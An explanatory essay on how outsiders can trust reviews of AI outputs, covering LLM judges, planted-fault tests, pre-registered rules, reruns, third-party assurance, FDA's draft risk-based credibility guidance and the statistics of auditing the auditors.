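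Her main reason is that these features are unreliable signs of truth. If a new AI method appears to beat an older one because some test questions were in its training data, other researchers who use the same data will replicate the false finding. A real improvement may fail to replicate if the test is too small to detect it. A sign can also help with one judgement but not another. Using a model of psychology studies, Hullman calculated that replication helped to show whether an effect was large compared with the noise, but did not improve decisions about whether the effect's reported direction was right.

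She also expects authors to adapt. If a tool favors results that hold up under many small changes to the analysis, researchers may avoid promising methods that work only in some conditions. She thinks keeping a human in charge doesn't remove the problem, because people often rely too much on a system's flags. She wants the developers of each tool to state what a flag is evidence of, which decision it should affect and when it is likely to mislead.

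In a paper Hullman describes, Baumann and colleagues call for a halt to AI-generated peer reviews until they pass rigorous tests. They report that AI reviews of conference papers were less varied than human ones, and that authors could manipulate them by having an AI rewrite the paper. Hullman thinks a halt until reviews cannot be manipulated would never end, because authors can tailor their papers to any measurable sign of quality.

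The defenders have the better case where a check has a right answer. An office can plant false citations or broken code and measure how many the tool finds, and a tool that does well leaves experts more time for harder questions. Hullman's case is stronger for judgements of scientific value, where developers have mostly shown that their tools can detect a feature, not that the feature identifies good research. But she argues about likely effects and doesn't measure whether AI review has made any field worse. Human reviewers also use many of the same features, often without saying so, and an explicit rule is at least easier to criticise.

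An AI reviewer could rerun the code, check the citations and confirm every reported number in the ten papers that all rely on one theory. It might also point out the shared theory, which would be useful if the human reviewers had missed it. Deciding whether to believe the theory would still require judgement, and a perfect score on the other checks would be no evidence that the AI reviewer had judged it correctly.

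## What outsiders need in order to trust a review

Most people who rely on a review took no part in it. The citizens who use the chatbot and the minister who defends it in public, for example, did not watch the officials work. They have no reason to trust even a good review unless they can see evidence that a bad one probably would not have produced.

A test with planted faults provides better evidence than a pass rate alone, but its value to outsiders depends on whether they know about every test the office ran. Suppose a careless reviewer catches 60% of faults. This reviewer has only a 5% chance of catching at least nine out of ten planted faults, so that result looks like good evidence of care. But if the office ran ten such tests and reported only the best one, the chance of reporting at least nine would be 38%. Outsiders can rule out selective reporting only if the office announced its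 tests beforehand or publishes all of them.

### Rules set in advance and records others can check

An office can also change a result by deciding late what counts as a fault. If 40 of the 1,000 chatbot answers contain a false statement and another 60 leave out the deadline, the fault rate is 4% if only false statements count and 10% if omissions count too. The office might be able to defend either rule, but if it chose after seeing both figures, outsiders would have reason to doubt its motives.

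The same problem arises when an evaluator combines several scores into one. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose that organisations submit evaluations to a shared pool. Each evaluation grades an AI system from 0 to 4 on eight dimensions, such as capability and safety. Suppose one system gets 4 for capability and 1 for safety, while another gets 2 and 3. If capability counts for 70% and safety for 30%, the first system wins 3.1 to 2.3. If those weights are swapped, the second wins 2.7 to 1.9. Raza and colleagues therefore prefer to report the dimensions separately. Anyone who needs a single figure must declare the weights before scoring and justify them for the intended use.

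They also set some limits that no other score can offset. For example, an AI agent's safety grade is 0 if at least 20% of its actions break a safety rule.

Once the review is over, outsiders need its instructions and raw verdicts. They could see from the instructions that nobody told the officials to look for deadlines. They could use the verdicts to recalculate the agreement between reviewers, look for topics with unusually many rejections and check whether the office left any answers out of its count.

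Publishing everything could expose personal details in citizens' questions, and a developer could train a chatbot or an LLM judge on the published test answers. The office could instead give an auditor confidential access to the questions and publish each test only after retiring it. To prove that it hasn't changed the test in the meantime, the office can publish a cryptographic hash at the start, which serves the same purpose as LIGO's sealed envelope. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file would almost certainly change the code.

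The records also have to identify exactly what the office tested. Raza and colleagues ask for an evidence package with the original scores, random seeds, text-generation settings, confidence intervals and the results of checking for test material in the training data. For an AI agent, rerunning the test also requires the version of the software environment, the task description and the agent's configuration.

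Small omissions from these records can matter. For example, an evaluator can score a multiple-choice test by the probability the model gives each option or by the answer it writes. The same model may get different scores under the two methods, so the evaluator has to record in the package which one they used.

### What a rerun can reveal

In Raza and colleagues' proposal, an independent evaluator reviews each evaluation against a checklist before it enters the pool. The checklist covers whether each test measures what it is meant to, whether results are stable across runs and raters, whether test material was in the training data, and whether the statistics are complete. Another independent evaluator then reruns 2% of the submissions from the recorded materials.

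The sample of reruns should include every submitting organisation at least once per cycle. Most of the remaining reruns go to submissions that scored close to a safety-critical limit. The evaluator flags any rerun whose result falls outside the organisation's reported confidence interval.

With 1,000 submissions, 2% means 20 reruns. If 50 submissions were seriously wrong, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them 64% of the time. The pool's managers would have a fair chance of learning that there is a problem, but they would find only one of the 50 on average. Twenty reruns can cover no more than 20 organisations, so a pool with many small contributors would need to rerun more than 2% to follow its own rule.

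The test for flagging a result is probably too lenient. Suppose the chatbot office reports that 87% of 1,000 answers passed, but a rerun gives 85%. The 95% interval around 87% runs from just under 85% to 89%, so nobody would flag the difference. That interval allows for the chance that another set of answers would have been better or worse. A rerun uses the same answers, so its result should be closer to the original. The office could set a better limit by repeating its own review and measuring how much the results vary.

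Rerunning a review can show that an organisation reported its results honestly and recorded its methods properly, but not that the methods were sound. For example, a judge that wasn't told to look for deadlines will overlook them again in the rerun. An outside evaluator who wants to know the review's error rates has to plant known faults in the outputs or label a fresh sample.

Nobody has yet shown that the scheme works. Raza and colleagues present it as a proposal and call empirical validation an essential next step. They also acknowledge that rerunning a sample reduces the conflict of interest in self-evaluation but doesn't remove it.

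### How much access an outsider needs

An outsider can only check what the office lets them see:

| What the outsider has | What they can check |
|---|---|
| The pass rate alone | Almost nothing about the review |
| The instructions and raw verdicts | Gaps in the instructions, arithmetic, agreement between reviewers |
| The chatbot's answers as well | Whether individual verdicts were right |
| Permission to submit planted answers | The catch rate and the true-pass rate |
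| Interviews with staff and internal records | Whether the office followed its procedure, and why it chose it |

An assessor without enough access might be tempted to fill the gaps by trusting the organisation. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, avoid this by making inadequate access a possible result of the assessment. Their framework, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, borrows a distinction from accounting. An audit checks whether a company's records are accurate, while assurance also examines the process that produced them. It has four steps:

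1. Identify the people responsible for the AI system, those who use it and those it affects.
2. Interview them about each stage of the system's life, from its original purpose to its monitoring in use, and collect the data, software, models and documents.
3. Grade the process and the outcome separately on each aspect of every stage, as "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" or "industry-leading".
4. Give the whole system one of four grades. The lowest is inadequate access. The others are failure to meet baseline expectations, meeting the baseline without evidence of best practice, and meeting best practice.

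Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems. One was a tool that a large private company had built to label business documents but abandoned before deployment. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The researchers interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second.

The interviews revealed problems that test scores would have missed. The company had built the document tool partly because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and a designer said that nobody had asked for it. A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, and one participant found it hard to answer questions about work done long before. A review office likewise has reason to record its decisions as it makes them, because the person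 who left deadlines out of the instructions may be gone when an auditor asks why.

However, Kim and colleagues tested the framework's interviews but not its examination of outcomes, because they collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system. On their own scale, this might count as inadequate access. They also used the first system's interviews to design the grading criteria, so applying those criteria to the same system was a weak test of them.

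Six experts responded mostly favourably to the framework after a ten-minute presentation, though some warned that different assessors might reach inconsistent judgements. Two teams could measure this by grading the same system separately, as the office does when it compares two officials. Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory and call for studies that follow systems over time.

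### Interests, disputes and qualifications

An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to please the client. Outsiders therefore need to know who chose the auditor, who paid and whether the auditor sells the client anything else. Disclosure doesn't remove bias, but it helps readers see which findings to examine most carefully. Kim and colleagues disclose that the accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the Carnegie Mellon center that funded their work. This is a reason to want their findings tested by someone with no stake in the demand for assurance, though it isn't evidence that the findings are wrong.

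An auditor described as "third-party" can still be connected to the organization whose system they review. Kim and colleagues define third parties as people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. They intend outside professionals to do the work, but a colleague from another department would meet the definition as written. The chatbot office should state the auditor's employer as well as their title.

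Few organisations may want an outside assessment. One of the six experts, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to one. If assessment is voluntary, those that agree may be the ones that expect to do well, and their results would then make the others look better than they are.

People affected by a verdict also need a way to challenge it. In Raza and colleagues' proposal, disagreements between the original evaluator, the reviewer and the person who reran the test go to a governing body, which decides from the recorded evidence and logs the outcome. The log lets outsiders see how often challenges succeed.

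A dispute process can introduce a new bias, though, because people mostly challenge the verdicts that hurt them. The office's original review rejected 150 answers, 60 faulty and 90 sound. If the chatbot's supplier successfully challenged all 90 false rejections, the reported fault rate would fall from 15% to 6%, although the true rate is 10%. The supplier has no reason to mention the 40 faulty answers that passed, so someone else has to recheck a sample of the answers that passed.

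Accreditation is meant to spare outsiders from investigating each auditor themselves. Kim and colleagues hope that AI assurance will follow accounting, with common standards and trained, independent professionals. A qualification is only as informative as the test for getting it, and a course certificate shows only attendance. An accreditor could instead give candidates a set of outputs with known faults, publish their catch rates and false alarms, and repeat the test regularly, preferably without warning, as Houston's forensic laboratory does with its analysts.

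A California bill introduced in 2025 (AB 1405) proposed a public register of auditors. Buyers could use it to find out who the auditors are, but not how many faults they miss, unless auditors had to measure this to be listed. Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators in the company is mainly about access. Evaluators who work alongside staff can find records that a visitor wouldn't know to ask for, but they may also come to share the staff's assumptions. Outsiders would still need to know how often the evaluators are wrong, and they should ask whether any law, contract or pledge that relies on auditors requires them to measure their error rate.

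### How much evidence is enough

An office that produced all this evidence for every review would have little time left for anything else. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, has proposed a way to decide how much evidence an AI model needs. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It has seven steps:

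1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's context of use, which means its exact role and whether other evidence will also help to answer the question.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

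The risk in step 3 depends on model influence (how much the answer relies on the model rather than on other evidence) and decision consequence (how serious the result of a wrong answer would be). FDA wants companies to rate each separately and then combine the ratings.

In one of FDA's two hypothetical examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials stayed under observation for 24 hours. The company now wants to use a model to predict which participants can safely go home. Its prediction alone would determine who goes home, so the model's influence is high. A wrong prediction could leave someone without treatment during a reaction, so the consequence is also high, and FDA rates the overall risk as high.

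For Drug B, an AI system examines images of every vial to check that it contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch. FDA therefore rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

Whether the sample reduces the model's influence depends on the kind of fault. If a machine underfills a whole batch, the sample will probably reveal it. But if only 1% of the vials are underfilled, a sample of 20 will miss them all 82% of the time, so the AI system is still the main safeguard against occasional faults.

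FDA asks for more information when the use is riskier. It may request minimal information for some low-risk models, and everything in the guidance and more for high-risk models, with stricter performance standards. FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk and the plan with the agency early, which also makes it harder to change the standards once the results are in.

#### Applying the steps to a review

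FDA wrote the guidance for models that produce evidence about drugs, but the office could use the same steps for its LLM judge. The question might be "Can this answer go to a citizen?", and the context of use would state whether an official also reads the answer. The ratings and evidence in this table are illustrations, not FDA's:

| What the judge does | Influence | Consequence | Risk | Evidence the office could require |
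|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides alone whether answers about benefits go out | High | High | High | Tests with each type of planted fault, blind tests, new labels for each chatbot version, an outside rerun |
| Gives a second opinion after an official has judged the answer | Low | High | Medium | A planted-fault test of the judge and the official together |
| Decides alone whether an answer is friendly enough | High | Low | Medium | A comparison with citizens' ratings |
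| Suggests friendlier wording for staff to consider | Low | Low | Low | A brief check by staff |

In the second row, the judge's influence is low only if the official records a verdict before seeing the judge's. When a person works with a model, FDA wants the evaluation to consider how the two perform together.

FDA also asks companies to describe the reference method, which is the procedure that supplied the right answers for the test data, and to summarise how well it performs. For the chatbot office, this would mean reporting how often the experts who labelled the calibration set make mistakes, which bears on the auditors' error rates. FDA also wants a confidence interval with every performance estimate, and test data independent of the data used to develop the model.

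Step 7 lists five options for a company whose evidence isn't good enough. The office could have officials read more of the answers, so that the decision depends less on the judge. It could test the judge more rigorously or give it more examples to learn from. It could add controls, such as an automatic search for a date in every answer about applications. It could use a different kind of judge. Or it could stop using the judge for questions about benefits and keep it for questions about opening hours.

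The office would also have to repeat some steps when conditions change. The FDA asks for continued monitoring and for plans that state what will trigger a new test. The office's triggers could include a new version of the chatbot, an update to the judge and a change in the eligibility rules.

#### What the framework leaves open

The guidance is not binding, and FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes it as a draft. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as awaiting finalisation. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain.

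The two drug examples also stop after step 3, because FDA thinks the right evidence depends too much on the details of each case. They show how to rate a risk but not what evidence would satisfy the agency. The first three steps draw on an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices, so the general approach is older than the draft.

FDA's framework also gives the regulator better grounds for trust than it gives the public. A company may submit its report to the agency or, in some cases, keep it and provide it only on request, such as during an inspection. Members of the public would have to trust FDA's judgement of evidence they can't see.

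The agency is considering a similar approach for medical devices that use generative AI. FDA (2026) released a discussion paper in August and invited comments until 19 October. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, explains that the paper rates risk by how independently a device acts and what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, including clinicians' reviews of samples of its work. This would work better for errors that come to light quickly, such as the chatbot's broken web links, than for its missing deadlines.

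### Who checks the checkers

If auditors have to show their error rates, someone has to measure those rates, and that person can make mistakes too. The sociologist Harry Collins described a similar problem in *Changing Order* (1985) and called it the experimenters' regress. His main example was the physicist Joseph Weber's 1969 claim to have detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing convincing.

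The physicists could not tell whose detectors worked without knowing whether there were waves strong enough to detect, and they could not know that without a working detector. Collins argued that experiments alone could not break this circle, and that the physicists ended the dispute partly through social judgements about whose work to believe. The chatbot office has the same problem when its judge reports no faults, because the answers may be good or the judge may be missing their faults.

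Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that the physicists could test a detector without knowing whether any gravitational waves were arriving. They put pulses of known energy into it and checked whether their analysis found them. The critics' method of analysis was better at finding these pulses than Weber's. Weber objected that real waves might have a different shape, but the critics still found no waves when they applied his method to their own data.

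Franklin also drew on evidence unrelated to the pulses. Weber had reported simultaneous signals in his own detector and another laboratory's, but the recordings he compared were about four hours apart because of a mix-up over time zones. His procedure had therefore found matches where there could be no real ones.

Collins did not accept that the pulses settled the matter, because physicists first had to assume that a pulse was a fair substitute for a gravitational wave. The same objection applies to planted faults, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Collins is right that no such test gives certainty. But Franklin's pieces of evidence rest on different assumptions, so together they are stronger than any one alone. The mistake about the time zones, for example, would still count as evidence even if the pulses were a poor substitute for real waves.

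The office can combine evidence in the same way. Its test with planted faults is useful only if they resemble natural ones. Other checks don't depend on that resemblance or require known right answers. If a judge changes its verdict when someone adds a blank line, or a spreadsheet loses rejections, the procedure is flawed whether or not the chatbot's answers are good. Passing these checks doesn't prove that a review is valid, but anyone who wants to dismiss several kinds of evidence against a review needs a separate excuse for each.

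### When another level of checking changes little

Each new level of review can often change the results of the one below only slightly, which makes the regress less worrying. Suppose an experienced official rechecks a random sample of 300 answers that the review passed and finds no faults. If 1% of the passed answers were faulty, a sample of that size would contain no faulty answers only about 5% of the time. The office can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate among passed answers is below about 1%.

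This assumes that the official never misses a fault. If the official catches only 80% of them, a true fault rate of 1.25% would produce the same number of discoveries as a rate of 1% with a perfect official. For n rechecked answers with no faults found, and a rechecker who catches a share c of the faults, the approximate upper limit is

upper limit = 3 / (n × c)

| Share of faults the rechecker catches | Upper limit after 300 answers with no faults found |
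|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 1.25% |
| 60% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 5.0% |

To bring the limit back to 1% with a rechecker who catches 80%, the office would need to recheck 375 answers instead of 300.

Someone may then ask how the office knows that the official catches 80% of faults. Suppose a colleague planted 100 faults and the official found 80. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 72% to 88%, and using the lower end would raise the limit from 1.25% to about 1.4%. The colleague could also have made mistakes. If five of the planted "faults" were not faults and the official rightly ignored them, the official found 80 of 95, or 84%, and the limit falls to about 1.2%. By this stage, further checking changes the limit by a fraction of a percentage point.

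The office can stop adding levels of checking when another level could no longer change its decision. If it can accept up to 2% faulty answers, the official must catch at least 50% of faults. Catching 80 out of 100 is far above that, so the office doesn't need to know whether the true rate is 76% or 84%. An office that could accept only 0.1% faulty answers would need about 3,750 rechecked answers with no faults found, even with the same official.

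The calculation fails if every level of review overlooks the same kind of fault. Suppose 5% of the passed answers leave out the deadline, but neither the reviewers nor the official knows that an answer should include it. The official rechecks 300 answers and reports no faults. The colleague, working from the same instructions, does not include missing deadlines among the planted faults and measures a catch rate of 80%. The formula gives an upper limit of 1.25%, although at least 5% of the answers are faulty. Adding more levels of officials with the same instructions would not reveal the missing deadlines, but a citizen who tried to apply might discover them.

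The limit also doesn't hold if the official can see that an answer passed the review and defers to that result, or if the office rechecks only the easy answers. Even a low rate of faulty answers can be too high. If the chatbot gives 100,000 answers a year, a rate of 1.25% means 1,250 faulty ones, which may be tolerable for wrong opening hours but not for advice that causes people to lose their housing.

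It is hard to estimate c for work that nobody can fully check, such as some alignment research. If c is close to zero for errors that nobody yet knows how to recognise, the upper limit is too high to be useful, however many studies the reviewer has rechecked without finding a fault.
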